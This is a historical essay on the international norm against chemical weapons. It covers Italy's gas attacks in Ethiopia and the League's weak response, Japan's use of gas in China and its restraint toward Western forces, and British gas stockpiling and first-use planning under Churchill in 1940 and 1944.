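Italy at first denied using gas, then argued before the League that its gas was a lawful reprisal for Ethiopian war crimes: the torture, beheading and castration of prisoners, the killing of non-combatants, and the use of expanding (dum-dum) bullets, which a Hague declaration had banned in 1899. Italy pointed out that nothing in the Protocol ruled out reprisals. Some of the atrocities were real, and the Italian delegation sent photographs to Geneva. But a fixer close to the Italian embassy in London had fabricated part of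 the evidence, documents about British dum-dum bullets.

The legal question was whether a state could use gas to punish an enemy that had not used it. The Committee of Thirteen, made up of the League Council members other than Italy, rejected Italy's argument that it could, and the Portuguese delegate condemned the use of gas whatever the reason. SIPRI agrees, arguing that other governments that reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first must have thought they would otherwise be giving up that right. SIPRI concedes that this is not conclusive, because a cautious government might have added the reservation anyway.

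Even if gas could be a reprisal for other crimes, the Italian campaign was neither limited nor aimed at making the enemy obey the law. Mussolini was already planning, nine months before the invasion, to use gas, when there were no Ethiopian war crimes to punish. Italy used it from December until at least mid-April, chose when and where to use it according to military need, and hit towns whose inhabitants had not mutilated anyone. Its early denials are also hard to reconcile with a reprisal, since an enemy is unlikely to change its conduct in response to a punishment that the other side denies inflicting.

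Italy had joined the Protocol without reserving any right to retaliate. It now claimed a right to use gas in response to bullets and knives, which was wider than the right France, the Soviet Union or Britain had reserved.

### The League's response

Haile Selassie protested to the League by telegram on 30 December 1935, a week after the first gas attack. On 3 January his government asked for an impartial inquiry. The Council took no action on the request and decided on 20 January that any investigation would be a matter for the International Red Cross. The League's secretary-general approached the Red Cross in April, but it declined on grounds of neutrality. Its president, Max Huber, was a friend of Pompeo Aloisi, the Italian delegate, and had just visited Mussolini in Rome.

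In March, Ethiopia also appealed outside the League to all the signatories of the Protocol, but only the United States replied. The telegram, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister Resident in Ethiopia (Engert)* (1936), explained that the United States, as a non-party, was "scarcely in a position to use its good offices". It added that the 1907 Hague land-war convention was not in force between Italy and Ethiopia because Italy had never ratified it.

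The bombing of Harar, an undefended city, on 29 March angered the British public and put the subject back on the agenda. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, wanted an inquiry into Italian conduct alone. He told his French counterpart, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, that a government's deliberate act was quite different from atrocities by undisciplined troops. Flandin insisted on examining the conduct of both sides, and the committee agreed with him. Britain then gave the committee a confidential note with proof that Italy had used gas, but France still opposed any accusation. On 9 April the committee appealed to both belligerents to respect the laws of war. Ethiopia protested that this put the victim on the same level as the invader.

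At the Council on 20 April, Aloisi repeated that no convention prevented Italy from using gas in reprisal. Eden denounced the gas attacks, and only the Portuguese and Australian delegates supported him. Badoglio entered Addis Ababa on 5 May.

The League had imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, not for the gas. Britain decided in mid-June to end them and wanted the League Assembly to share the decision. On 30 June Haile Selassie, now in exile, addressed the Assembly. He described the gas attacks and accused the League of failing its duty to treat a war on one member as a war on all. The sanctions ended that summer, and no state had suffered any penalty for breaking the Protocol.

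### What Britain and France took from it

The French and British governments had known about the Italian preparations since the summer of 1935. France wanted Mussolini as an ally against Germany and would not risk losing his support over gas. Britain had the same interest but was more worried about precedent. On 30 March 1936 Eden told fellow ministers that they had to prevent dictatorships from using gas in a future European war. Some of the British reaction concerned prestige more than law. Eden also remarked that the attacks damaged the white man's reputation in Africa.

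British officials had already tried to use publicity as a deterrent. In September 1935 Sir Robert Vansittart, the head of the Foreign Office, proposed spreading reports of Italian gas bombing as soon as war broke out, whether or not they were true, to deter Italy from using gas. False reports appeared in October. They did not deter Italy, and presumably made it easier to dismiss the true reports in December.

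Neither government treated the Protocol as dead. Richard Overy's 2024 EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* says that people in Britain still generally assumed international law prohibited gas. But the Protocol had not protected Ethiopia, so it was a weak reason to go without protection. Aden, Gibraltar and Malta had asked London for gas masks before the war began, and Malta built shelters. When Addis Ababa fell, the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, began looking for a place to put a shelter in the embassy garden. The case also gave any government with a gas programme a good argument for keeping it, since Ethiopia had kept its promise and supplied evidence but still had no way to make Italy stop.

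### Sixty years of denial

Italian censors kept the use of gas out of the press during the war, and Italian forces tortured a Polish doctor, Maximilian Belau, into signing a denial that they had bombed a hospital. He withdrew it once he was back in Europe and told the Red Cross about the gas. Mussolini authorised gas again on 8 June 1936, this time against the resistance. A writer in The New York Review of Books describes an attack in spring 1939 on a cave where fighters had taken shelter with their families and local villagers. Well over a thousand people probably died, some from mustard gas and others by execution after they surrendered.

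After 1945 Ethiopia took the crimes to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, but Carnevale says British obstruction prevented any serious discussion. Denial was somewhat easier in Italy because commanders had kept gas well away from their own troops, so most veterans could honestly say they had never seen it used. The air force had counted the bombs more than fifty years earlier, but Defence Minister Domenico Corcione admitted only in 1996 that Italy had used gas, and the army's historical office confirmed it in 2005.

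### Fear, shame and the choice of victim

The norm against gas had some effect on Italian behaviour. Mussolini paused the attacks when foreign opinion was most dangerous to him, instructed Aloisi to say that the gas only disabled men for a few hours, and looked for a legal excuse when denial failed. A government that considered gas an ordinary weapon would not have needed to do any of this. But Italy lied about its use of gas rather than ending it, and the January pause may have been due as much to fear of tougher sanctions as to shame.

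Ethiopia was a recognised state, a member of the League and a party to the Protocol, so the law plainly covered Italy's use of gas there. Defenders of the norm therefore cannot excuse this case as they might the earlier colonial wars. European governments may still have cared less because the victims were African, which would mean that the norm was weaker outside Europe than its wording suggests.

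Deterrence explains the choice of victim more easily. Italy used gas on an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, as Japan later did in China. It did not use gas on the British in North Africa, although Mussolini was still in power. According to Grip and Hart, Italy kept chemical stores in Libya during the Ethiopian war, and in the Second World War British forces captured drums of what was probably mustard gas outside Benghazi. Fear of retaliation is the obvious reason for Italy's restraint, but British troops also had masks and Ethiopian soldiers did not, so gas would have been less useful in Libya even without the risk of retaliation.

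## Japan's use of gas in China, 1937–45

Japan began using gas in China in July 1937, and Chinese records of its attacks continue until May 1945. Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so China had no claim under it, but Japan was still bound by the older Hague rules on poison and gas projectiles. China had no gas of its own, and most of its soldiers had no masks. Some improvised masks by wrapping crushed charcoal in cloth.

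The Japanese army had been making mustard and tear gas since 1929 on Okunoshima, an island in Hiroshima prefecture, and had opened a school of gas warfare at Narashino in 1933. The army marked its gas munitions by colour. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Description of the ACW* (abandoned chemical weapons) lists yellow for mustard and lewisite, an arsenic-containing blister agent that acts faster than mustard. Red stood for agents that cause violent sneezing and vomiting, green for tear gas, blue for phosgene and brown for hydrogen cyanide.

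### From sneezing gas to mustard

Papers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, show that in 1937 it used gas mainly to test it and to gain experience for an expected war with the Soviet Union. Wakabayashi writes in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (1994) that many field commanders objected because they found gas demeaning and feared that troops would come to rely on it. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance was so strong that commanders dropped these objections.

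Imperial General Headquarters in Tokyo approved a request from General Hata Shunroku to use tear and sneezing gas, and his troops used both in the Suchow and Hankow campaigns of 1938. Hata told American interrogators in 1946 that his men could use sneezing gas "at any time" and that unmasked Chinese soldiers fled as soon as they were exposed to it. Japanese officers called it "special smoke" and maintained that it was not poison gas because it did not kill or maim. But an army training paper of April 1939 describes Chinese soldiers who suffocated with their noses and mouths pressed into the ground to escape it. The Hague Declaration applied only to projectiles, a gap Germany had used at Ypres, so it did not cover the candles from which the army often released the smoke.

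The army also tried to keep the evidence out of enemy hands. In June 1938 Chinese troops near Anking took a gas plan marked "burn after use" from a dead Japanese officer. It gave the number of cylinders for each section and required hourly wind reports. China sent the plan to the League of Nations, citing its mention of "green gas" as proof of chlorine attacks. Green was the Japanese code for tear gas, and Colonel Joseph Stilwell, the American military attaché, doubted the chlorine claim when he forwarded the papers. The League Council had already condemned Japan's use of gas in May, and in September it called for an investigation. Japan, which had left the League in 1933, suffered no penalty.

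Japan's first use of blister agents is harder to date. A British doctor, H. Talbot, examined 19 soldiers from the fighting at Matang in July 1938 and diagnosed mustard poisoning. Six were gravely ill, and one of those had lost both eyes. An officer of the US Chemical Warfare Service who read Talbot's report thought the blindness suggested lewisite, and that the Japanese were running a small field trial with the Chinese as "test animals". According to a later American summary, however, there was no proof that Japan had used lethal gas before the autumn of 1939.

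On 13 May 1939 Imperial General Headquarters issued Directive 452, which ordered field units to use "special material yellow" and study its value in operations. That July a battalion in Shanxi province, on orders from its superiors, planned a bombardment with yellow and red shells, according to a unit report described in The Japan Times' *Detailed report documents Japan's use of nerve agents in Second Sino-Japanese War* (2019). The headline is wrong, since neither kind of shell contained a nerve agent.

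American investigators concluded in 1946 that the army chief of staff had probably authorised the use of gas in China without asking Emperor Hirohito. Later discoveries make this less likely. Directives like number 452 normally went out with the emperor's knowledge. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a history excerpt on the blog Far Outliers, reports that in July 1940 he approved a request to let the commander in southern China use gas.

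### Yichang, October 1941

The best-documented attack took place at Yichang, a Japanese-held city on the Yangtze. Chinese troops attacked uphill and broke through a belt of strongpoints around the city, and the Japanese fired gas shells at them from the rear and flanks. From 8 to 10 October, Japanese aircraft dropped about 300 gas bombs and artillery fired perhaps a thousand gas shells.

The American attaché in Chungking dismissed the first Chinese reports as vague and unreliable. He and his superiors took them more seriously after Jack Belden, an American journalist whom the embassy trusted, visited the front and spoke to casualties and Red Cross doctors, though Belden had not seen the attack. The Chinese claimed 1,350 gas casualties, including 750 deaths. Grunden, in *No Retaliation in Kind* (2017), relies on a later inquiry by an American chemical officer, who confirmed 1,600 casualties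 and 600 deaths. The officer identified mustard and tear gas and thought lewisite possible. His colleagues in Washington had already concluded that the gas was lewisite, because some men died within half an hour and mustard rarely kills that quickly.

On either count, more than a third of the casualties died, compared with about 1 per cent at the British clearing stations of 1917–18. The lack of masks and medical care explains part of the difference. Japanese infantry may also have shot or bayoneted some of the men after they were gassed, a practice the historian Awaya Kentaro describes as common. Awaya and his colleague Yoshimi Yoshiaki concluded from Japanese documents that only the last-minute use of gas saved the garrison from a disastrous defeat.

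General Sherman Miles, the acting head of US Army intelligence, summarised the evidence for President Roosevelt and others on 15 November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor. He expected the Japanese to use gas "whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable", which proved correct in China but not in the Pacific.

### Counting the attacks

The Chinese government had announced 876 gas attacks by November 1941. Nationalist figures from 1946 list 1,312 attacks and 36,968 casualties for the whole war. A brief prepared for the Tokyo trial gives the same number of attacks but 26,968 casualties, including 2,086 dead, so one of the casualty totals probably contains a copying error. These figures come almost entirely from battles fought by regular troops, most of them Nationalist.

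Chi Hsueh-jen's history of chemical warfare, which the Chinese army published in 1991, raises the totals to 2,091 attacks and about 80,000 casualties. Wakabayashi, in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (1992), gives the breakdown:

| Target | Attacks | Casualties | Casualties per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forces | 1,668 | 47,000, about 6,000 of them killed | 28 |
| Communist guerrillas and civilians around them | 423 | 33,000 | 78 |

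Chi could identify the agent in 671 attacks, and in 125 of those it was mustard or another lethal gas. Most of the gas was therefore sneezing or tear gas, as the Japanese generals said. But it was still dangerous, because men it disabled could be shot or bayoneted, and a count of gas fatalities would not include those deaths.

Chi's book had a political purpose, since China was then pressing Japan to remove the munitions it had left behind. Awaya still judged it highly reliable because it agrees with Japanese army papers on many points. Wakabayashi worked partly from newspaper summaries, and he later wrote that Chi had shown that Communist troops and civilians made up almost 80 per cent of the victims. His own breakdown gives them about 41 per cent. The Japanese army burned most of its records in August 1945, so nobody is likely to improve much on these totals.

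### The orders that protected Western troops

In July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, forbade them to use gas. That December, as Japan attacked the Western powers, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas against them. Most of the officers the Americans questioned after the war thought only the emperor could have lifted this ban, according to US Army Forces, Pacific's *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946). Instructors at the Narashino school said it gave up offensive training in 1942 because the emperor feared that troops would use gas without authority.

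There were a few breaches. Japanese soldiers on Guadalcanal used toxic smoke against American troops on 23 and 28 January 1943, and Grunden thinks they were desperate and acting without a plan. Over the same two years the Japanese army used more gas in China, including mustard and lewisite.

In the summer of 1944 Tokyo recalled gas munitions from the troops to rear depots, for fear that an isolated unit might use them and provoke full-scale retaliation against Japan. The army also feared that if Germany turned to gas in desperation, the Allies would retaliate against Japan as well. Tokyo was even prepared to ignore small-scale Allied use of gas to avoid a general gas war. That July, orders to troops around Leyte in the Philippines banned the use of "special smokes" and other gas without a special order, so that the Allies would have no excuse to retaliate. According to a US Sixth Army report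 quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz, prisoners said that units from company level up had toxic munitions, including mustard shells. The recall was evidently incomplete, or the prisoners' information predated it.

General Tojo Hideki, prime minister and war minister until July 1944, told his interrogators that the General Staff had wanted to use gas against the Americans, especially in the Marianas campaign of that summer, and that he refused. He cited Japan's obligations under international law, American industrial capacity, and the exposure of Japan's crowded islands to air attack. The legal reason is hard to believe because he admitted approving the use of sneezing gas in China, but the other two are more credible. He was facing trial and had good reason to say that he had forbidden gas, but fear of American industry was a less flattering motive than respect for treaties, and other officers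 also cited fear.

### Did American warnings matter?

In June 1942 Roosevelt threatened retaliation if Japan went on using gas in China, and in April 1943 he threatened it if any Axis power used gas on any ally. Grunden thinks the warnings had an effect. Tojo said that one of them "strengthened my own ideas", and General Akiyama Kinsei, a former head of the Narashino school, believed Roosevelt's threat had probably stopped gas warfare from spreading across the Pacific. But Akiyama had left that post in 1940, so he may not have known why the high command decided as it did.

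The order of events suggests that the warnings mattered less than American strength. Roosevelt had denounced Japan's use of gas in China as early as 1938, but he did not threaten retaliation until June 1942, months after the Japanese army had banned gas in Indochina and in the attack on the Western powers. In China, where he was trying to protect an ally, extended deterrence failed for at least a year, and Japan's use of gas rose after the 1942 threat.

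The threat was also largely empty at first because the United States did not have enough gas in the Pacific to carry it out. EuropeNow's review of Dorsey's book stresses another obstacle, that the Allies wanted solid proof that using gas was approved Japanese policy and did not have it for China. But Miles had told the president in 1941 that the evidence in a few cases was conclusive. When the Chinese ambassador in London brought more evidence to the Pacific War Council in July 1942, a month after Roosevelt's warning, the other governments ignored it. The gas shortage and the Allies' unwillingness to act probably mattered more than any lack of proof.

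A lack of military need explains some of Japan's restraint. In the first months of the Pacific war its troops were winning without gas. Grunden adds that they tended to use gas when attacking across open country and had less use for it when defending small islands at close quarters. But gas had rescued the defending garrison at Yichang. By the summer of 1944 the Japanese were losing, and the General Staff asked for gas. If lack of need had been the main constraint, the ban should have ended then.

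Limited supply is a more serious explanation. At its peak Okunoshima could make about 380 tons of all agents a month, including some 200 tons of mustard. Even at its peak total output, it would have needed 27 years to make the 124,000 tons that all the armies used in the First World War. Its output was ample for attacks on men without masks, but not for a long exchange with the United States. Production stopped in mid-1944, and in September the army converted the island's main plant to ordinary explosives. The staff considered gassing the beaches against an American landing in Japan, but rejected the idea because stocks were too small and they needed the remaining aircraft for suicide attacks. They also knew that Japanese cities could not withstand retaliation. The government had issued nearly ten million civilian masks, many of poor quality, and had built four public gas shelters.

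These shortages and the fear of retaliation are complementary explanations, because the shortages made retaliation more frightening. An army that can make only a little gas can still use it against an enemy that has none, but using it against a bigger producer would start an exchange it expects to lose. This is probably why Japan restricted gas in the Pacific so early and kept using it in China. Roosevelt's warnings confirmed a judgement that Tokyo had already made. His promise not to use gas first may have helped as much as his threats, since it let Japan hold back without expecting an American gas attack anyway.

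The norm against gas had little influence on Japanese decisions. Some commanders disliked gas in 1937 but were using it routinely within a year. But officers insisted that sneezing smoke was not really gas, which suggests they knew the norm had some force abroad.

### The Tokyo trial and the shells left in China

Prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal had evidence for a possible case against Japan over its use of gas. Colonel Thomas Morrow, an American lawyer, went to China in the spring of 1946 and collected medical testimony and analyses of captured shells. In his draft brief of 13 May, he accused Japan of "the outlawed use of poison gas". By then Lieutenant Colonel John Beebe of the US Chemical Warfare Service had questioned Tojo and Hata for an inquiry into what the United States could learn from Japan's gas programme.

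The revised brief of 24 May left out almost all of Morrow's evidence. Its drafters argued that Japan had mostly used tear, sneezing and vomiting gas, and that gas accounted for a small share of more than 3.8 million Chinese casualties. They also noted that Tojo had told Beebe that American police used such gases too, and had asked, "How about the atom bomb?" The Chemical Warfare Service also had reason to avoid a conviction, which could have made it harder for the United States to develop gas weapons. Wakabayashi reports that Morrow still raised the subject in court over two days in August but was then sent home without explanation, and that the prosecution let it drop, leaving the judges little to rule on.

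Yuki Tanaka, quoted in the Associated Press's *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII* (1988), guessed that the United States wanted Japan's knowledge of biological warfare. American officials did grant immunity to the leaders of Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit, in exchange for data. China seems to have tried at least one officer for ordering the use of gas in May 1942, according to a 1998 news report listed in *Poison Gas in World War II* on the website HistClo.

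With no judgment against it, the Japanese government still refused in the early 1990s to admit that its army had used chemical weapons. By then China claimed that two million gas shells and canisters remained on its soil, while a Japanese estimate reported in 1996 put the number at 700,000. An accident with abandoned weapons in 2003 was serious enough that President Hu Jintao and Prime Minister Koizumi Junichiro discussed it at a summit. Japan has since agreed to destroy the munitions, and the work in China continues. General Kawabe Masakazu, a former chief of staff in China, had told Beebe that nobody there had mustard, lewisite or phosgene, but the Cabinet Office lists all three among the agents the army left behind.

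## Britain and France: gas held for retaliation, 1939–45

Italy and Japan used gas on enemies that had none, but in September 1939 Britain and France went to war against a country that could certainly make gas and that they expected to use it. Both had reserved the right to answer gas with gas, and both announced that they would not use it first. France was out of the war within ten months. Britain never used its gas on Germany, but in 1940 and again in 1944 its leaders seriously considered being the first to use it.

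### The declarations of September 1939

The British and French governments published a joint declaration on 3 September 1939, the day they went to war, in answer to President Roosevelt's appeal against bombing civilians. Lord Mottistone read the full text to the House of Lords ten days later (Hansard, 1939). The two governments promised to attack only strictly military objectives, to follow the rules on submarine warfare and to abide by the Geneva Protocol. They would take whatever action they considered appropriate if the enemy broke any of these restrictions.

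That last condition was wider than the release clauses in their reservations. Read literally, it freed them to use gas if Germany bombed a town. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, presented all the restrictions as conditional on similar restraint by Germany, which was already bombing Polish towns. But a political statement could not relax their treaty obligations, and nobody in the Lords suggested answering bombs with gas.

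Mottistone argued on moral grounds that Britain should not break its word, even to win a certain victory. He denied that fear was a motive, since factories in the Empire could go on building aircraft beyond the reach of German bombers. He was speaking mainly about bombing, and that part of the declaration no longer held by 1942, when the RAF was attacking whole residential districts of German cities.

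As he left Berlin, Britain's ambassador had asked whether Germany would observe the Protocol. Germany replied through the Swiss minister in London, and Halifax read the reply to the Lords on 14 September. In the translation printed in Hansard's *War and Civilians*, Germany promised to observe the prohibitions for the duration of the war but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed them. Germany had joined the Protocol without a reservation, but this note amounted to one. According to Schmidt's history of the British gas programme, *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), neither side trusted the other to keep to the arrangement for long.

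Lord Strabolgi, who spoke for Labour and regarded an illegal attack on any ally as an attack on Britain, asked whether the German promise covered Poland. Halifax thought it did, though the phrase he relied on came from Hitler's separate letter to Roosevelt about bombing. On 4 October an MP asked whether Germany had used gas bombs in Poland. R. A. Butler, answering for the government, replied that he would need notice of the question, and Hansard records nothing further from him. The government seems to have felt little urgency about finding out whether its own release clause applied.

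### Masks for the whole population

The British Home Office's first booklet on air raid precautions, published in July 1935, dealt only with gas. SIPRI considers this emphasis deliberate. Officials expected high explosive to do most of the damage and had reason to suspect that gassing a city would not appeal to an attacker. But most people were convinced that gas would be used, and if they felt helpless against it, they would panic in any raid and ignore the advice about bombs. Gas was also easier to protect people against than high explosive.

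Some of the public's fear rested on a misquoted lecture. Writers in the 1930s often repeated that one large gas bomb on Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone between Regent's Park and the Thames. SIPRI traces the claim to a gas expert's 1928 lecture to a military audience. He estimated from figures for London fog that about a quarter of a ton of an arsenic-based irritant per square mile might produce a cloud as dense as fog. Such a cloud would rarely have killed anybody. Five months later, in a parliamentary debate, a former minister of munitions turned the estimate into the Piccadilly story, and his name gave it authority.

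By 1937 the British government had more than 5 million respirators in store. It handed out over 30 million after the Munich crisis of September 1938 and the German occupation of Prague the following March. Two years into the war it had almost 4 million children's masks and anti-gas helmets. Every household received leaflets, and the BBC was ready to broadcast gas warnings. Schmidt mentions recent evidence that most of the masks contained significant amounts of asbestos.

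### How much gas Britain had

Britain built up its stocks of gas more slowly than its supply of masks. In 1936 its plants could make 20 tons of mustard a week, or about 1,000 tons a year, which was less than 1 per cent of the gas all armies had used in the First World War. That July the Committee of Imperial Defence ordered a pilot plant to make another 50 tons a week of Runcol, an agent developed as an alternative to mustard. Research was based at Porton Down, the army's testing ground in Wiltshire, where the number of scientists rose from 23 in 1922 to 152 in 1938.

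The War Cabinet increased gas production in October 1939. Winston Churchill, who became prime minister in May 1940, asked at the end of June how much gas the country was making each month. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper whose account draws largely on declassified papers, names two plants in Cheshire, at Randle and Rocksavage, and a third in Lancashire. In October 1940 Churchill demanded to know why Randle was not working at full capacity. He wrote that the Germans would certainly use gas "when they feel the pinch".

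A year later the programme was still uneven. A minister reported to Churchill in a minute of 20 November 1941 that he had authorised millions of pounds for more mustard and phosgene capacity, because the Air Ministry had asked for more gas than the existing plants could supply. The army's weapons were faring less well, according to an attached note. The General Staff had rejected a chemical rocket after its design and production were in order, and the chemical mortar had only just gone into production.

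By April 1942 Churchill could offer the Soviet Union at least 1,000 tons of mustard gas by the first available ship, about a year's output at the 1936 rate. By 1944 the RAF had more than 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks, and the army had almost 4.5 million gas shells and mines. The programme employed about 5,300 people, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production had another 500 working on containers and spray tanks. In 1942 Britain secretly supplied chemical weapons to Australia in case Japan used gas there, according to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017).

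France had made and used mustard gas between the wars. Germany attacked in May 1940 and France signed an armistice in June, and neither army used gas on the other, so France's reservation never took effect. That France didn't use gas even while losing a war for its survival probably doesn't show much about principle. The defeat was quick, and the French armies were retreating through their own towns, along roads full of refugees, where any gas they used would have fallen on French civilians.

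### Gas on the beaches, 1940

British staff officers doubted early on that the policy of using gas only in retaliation would survive a crisis. At a joint meeting in April 1940, army and air staffs noted that there might be "a change of heart" once the war became really grim. On 15 June, eleven days after the last troops left Dunkirk, General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, circulated a memorandum, *The Use of Gas in Home Defence*, proposing to use gas against a German landing even if the Germans had not used it.

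Dill's main argument was that troops crowded on a beach in the confusion of a landing would be an excellent target, and that gas sprayed from aircraft would probably hit more of them than explosives could. Aircraft could also deliver it quickly, which mattered because there might be little warning. He answered the obvious objection by writing that Britain's existence was at stake and the enemy recognised no rules except expediency, so Britain should use whatever offered the best chance of success.

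The objections came from inside the army. The Director of Home Defence wrote that Britain would throw away "the incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges" for a minor tactical surprise, and that German retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. He valued the pledge for the reputation it brought and did not argue that Britain was legally bound by it. Major-General Henderson, who worked directly under Dill, objected on moral grounds alone. He wrote that if Britain started gas warfare, "some of us would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won".

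Churchill sided with Dill. The National Interest quotes him telling the cabinet in May that Britain had the right to do what it liked with its own territory, including contaminating its beaches. On 30 June he wrote to General Hastings Ismay, his chief military adviser, that no targets could be better for mustard gas than any beaches where the Germans landed. He saw no need to wait for the Germans to use gas first, because they would use it anyway if they thought it would benefit them. But he asked for the Home Defence command's opinion.

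The RAF assigned the work to twelve squadrons along the east coast, from Lossiemouth in Scotland to West Malling in Kent. Lysanders, small army co-operation aircraft, would carry two 250 lb spray tanks each, and Wellington bombers two of 1,000 lb. The planning extended to Ireland. Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas* describes a draft directive of 24 June that would have let the RAF commander in Northern Ireland use gas on German invaders and any members of the Irish Republican Army helping them. A secret memorandum of May 1941 put the general commanding British troops in Ireland in charge of gas there, and expressly included the neutral Irish state.

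The British reservation did not cover any of this, because Germany had not used gas. Churchill's point about territory had no basis in the Protocol, which bans gas in war wherever the fighting takes place, and in any case neutral Ireland was not British territory. His other argument, that the Germans would use gas when it suited them, would have made the promise meaningless, since either side could always say that about the other. Dill's appeal to national survival resembled the doctrine of military necessity that German lawyers had used to defend gas in the First World War.

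By the autumn, officials were again writing about gas as a means of retaliation. "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply", Churchill wrote on 28 September, in a minute about the possible gassing of German civilians. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) repeats the sentence and covers two cases, a gas attack as part of an invasion and one meant only to break civilian morale. In an invasion, the Air Staff wanted to put the military situation first, even if the Germans had gassed British civilians. It would have sprayed the landing beaches, the ports supplying the invasion and the airfields from which German airborne troops were taking off.

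In October 1940 the heads of British intelligence, Cavendish-Bentinck, Stephens and colleagues (1940), judged that Germany was ready to start gas warfare whenever it liked, and that its decision would probably depend on whether Britain could retaliate more effectively. They warned that Germany might make gas the main surprise of an invasion if it doubted that Britain could hit back at once, so the British threat had to be believable.

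The beach plan could not have deterred the Germans, because they did not know about it. It became public only many years after the war, according to The Independent's *Churchill’s secret chemical war*. The plan was meant for use in battle, and it is unclear whether the government ever formally gave it up. Churchill's "never begin" concerned German civilians, not invading soldiers, and work on spray tanks continued. If the Germans had landed that summer, Britain might well have become the first country to use gas in the European war.

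### The promise to the Soviet Union, 1942

In March 1942 Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador, told Churchill over lunch that there were signs the Germans would use gas in their spring offensive. Stalin's *Correspondence with Winston S. Churchill and Clement R. Attlee* shows that Churchill consulted his colleagues and the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services, and then assured Stalin that Britain would treat any use of gas on the Soviet Union exactly as if it were directed at Britain. Churchill wrote that he had an immense store of gas bombs and would use them on suitable targets in western Germany. He also suggested a public warning, which might deter the Germans, but said he would first need time to get Britain's gas defences fully ready.

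Stalin accepted on 29 March. He wanted the warning by early May, offered to issue a similar one on Britain's behalf, and asked Churchill to include Finland, which was fighting alongside Germany. Churchill agreed to mention the Finns, "though I do not see how we can get at them". He also offered the 1,000 tons of mustard, with 1,000 tons of bleach for decontamination. Stalin asked instead for other decontaminants, which he said the Soviet Union needed more urgently. He had earlier asked for means of retaliation too, so this choice may reflect the state of Soviet mustard stocks, or only how badly the army lacked protection.

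Churchill gave the warning in a broadcast on 10 May, without mentioning Finland. According to the text in *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War* (1942), he said that Britain was resolved not to use "this odious weapon" unless the Germans used it first. He added that if Britain was satisfied that the Germans had made "unprovoked use" of it against the Russians, it would carry gas warfare as widely as possible against military objectives in Germany.

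The National Interest prints a version of the speech in which Churchill threatens German cities and towns. He did not use those words, but earlier in the same broadcast he had said the RAF would attack a long list of German cities with war industries, and had advised their inhabitants to leave. EuropeNow describes RAF plans from 1943–44 to smother German cities with gas at the first sign that Germany was using it.

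Churchill's promise was a clear case of extended deterrence, and the reservation covered it. In one respect he promised more restraint than the reservation required. He said that only German use would count, passing over the argument that Japan's use of gas in China had already released Britain from the Protocol.

Phillips (2022), in *Eighty years ago the British risk compromising Ultra intelligence*, connects Churchill's broadcast with a decoded German message suggesting that a gas attack might be in preparation. He thinks the message, though ambiguous and not marked urgent, was enough to make Churchill repeat in public what he had promised in private. The Germans could have learned from a warning based on it that Britain was reading their codes. But Churchill had raised the idea of a public warning in March and promised one on 10 April, so the message may only have confirmed a decision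 he had already made.

A report in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* found that the British public generally approved of the speech, although it risked gas attacks on British cities for the sake of the Soviet Union. The report found little nervousness and noted that few people had started carrying their gas masks again. John Tinker wrote to Churchill to suggest retaliating with explosives instead of gas. The Churchill Archives Centre (1942) has the letter, which Churchill annotated.

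After the first warning, German radio said nothing for 24 hours and then announced that Germany would abide by its pledge of 1939, according to a New Zealand press report of April 1943. The broadcast shows that Berlin had heard the warning, but not that it had been planning to use gas. Churchill repeated the warning in April 1943, after the Soviet embassy passed on information that gas had reached German armies in the east. Stalin supported the new threat in a telegram (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in adding his own, an American official noted (Dunn, 1943, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*).

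The discovery of gas held for retaliation could also cause alarm. In December 1943 German bombers sank the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed 83 military personnel. The Allies kept its presence secret because the Germans might have expected an Allied gas attack and struck first.

### Churchill's minute of July 1944

Early in 1944 Churchill wanted to cut the number of people working in the gas programme. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised him to wait until after the Normandy landings, and he agreed to reconsider thirty days after D-Day. That fell on 6 July, the day he sent Ismay a four-page minute proposing to use gas on Germany, though this may be a coincidence.

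V-1 flying bombs had been falling on London for three weeks, and the Allied armies were still confined to a corner of Normandy. Churchill would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He wanted "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas, mainly mustard, would be to Britain's advantage. He thought it might help the armies gain ground and stop all work at the V-1 launching sites. If the expected long-range rockets did serious damage to centres of government and labour, he was prepared to drench the cities of the Ruhr and others with gas, so that most of their people would need constant medical care.

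Churchill dismissed moral objections in advance. He wrote that everybody had used gas in the last war without complaint from the Church, although many people had in fact complained in 1915. Bombing open cities had been thought forbidden in that war, he added, but now everybody did it, and the change was a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. He also argued that explosives caused just as much suffering and that nearly everyone recovered from gas. He believed that only fear of retaliation had kept the Germans from using gas on the Normandy beaches, and that Britain could probably deliver 20 tons for every ton it received. He did not mention the Protocol. He would have to persuade Stalin and Roosevelt, but he told Ismay to leave that out of the calculation.

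After Churchill complained about the delay on 25 July, the Chiefs of Staff produced a report within three days. It listed about 60 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants as possible targets. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that the RAF had enough mustard to contaminate 900 square miles, more than the combined area of Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne, Essen, Frankfurt and Kassel. The chiefs nevertheless advised against using gas.

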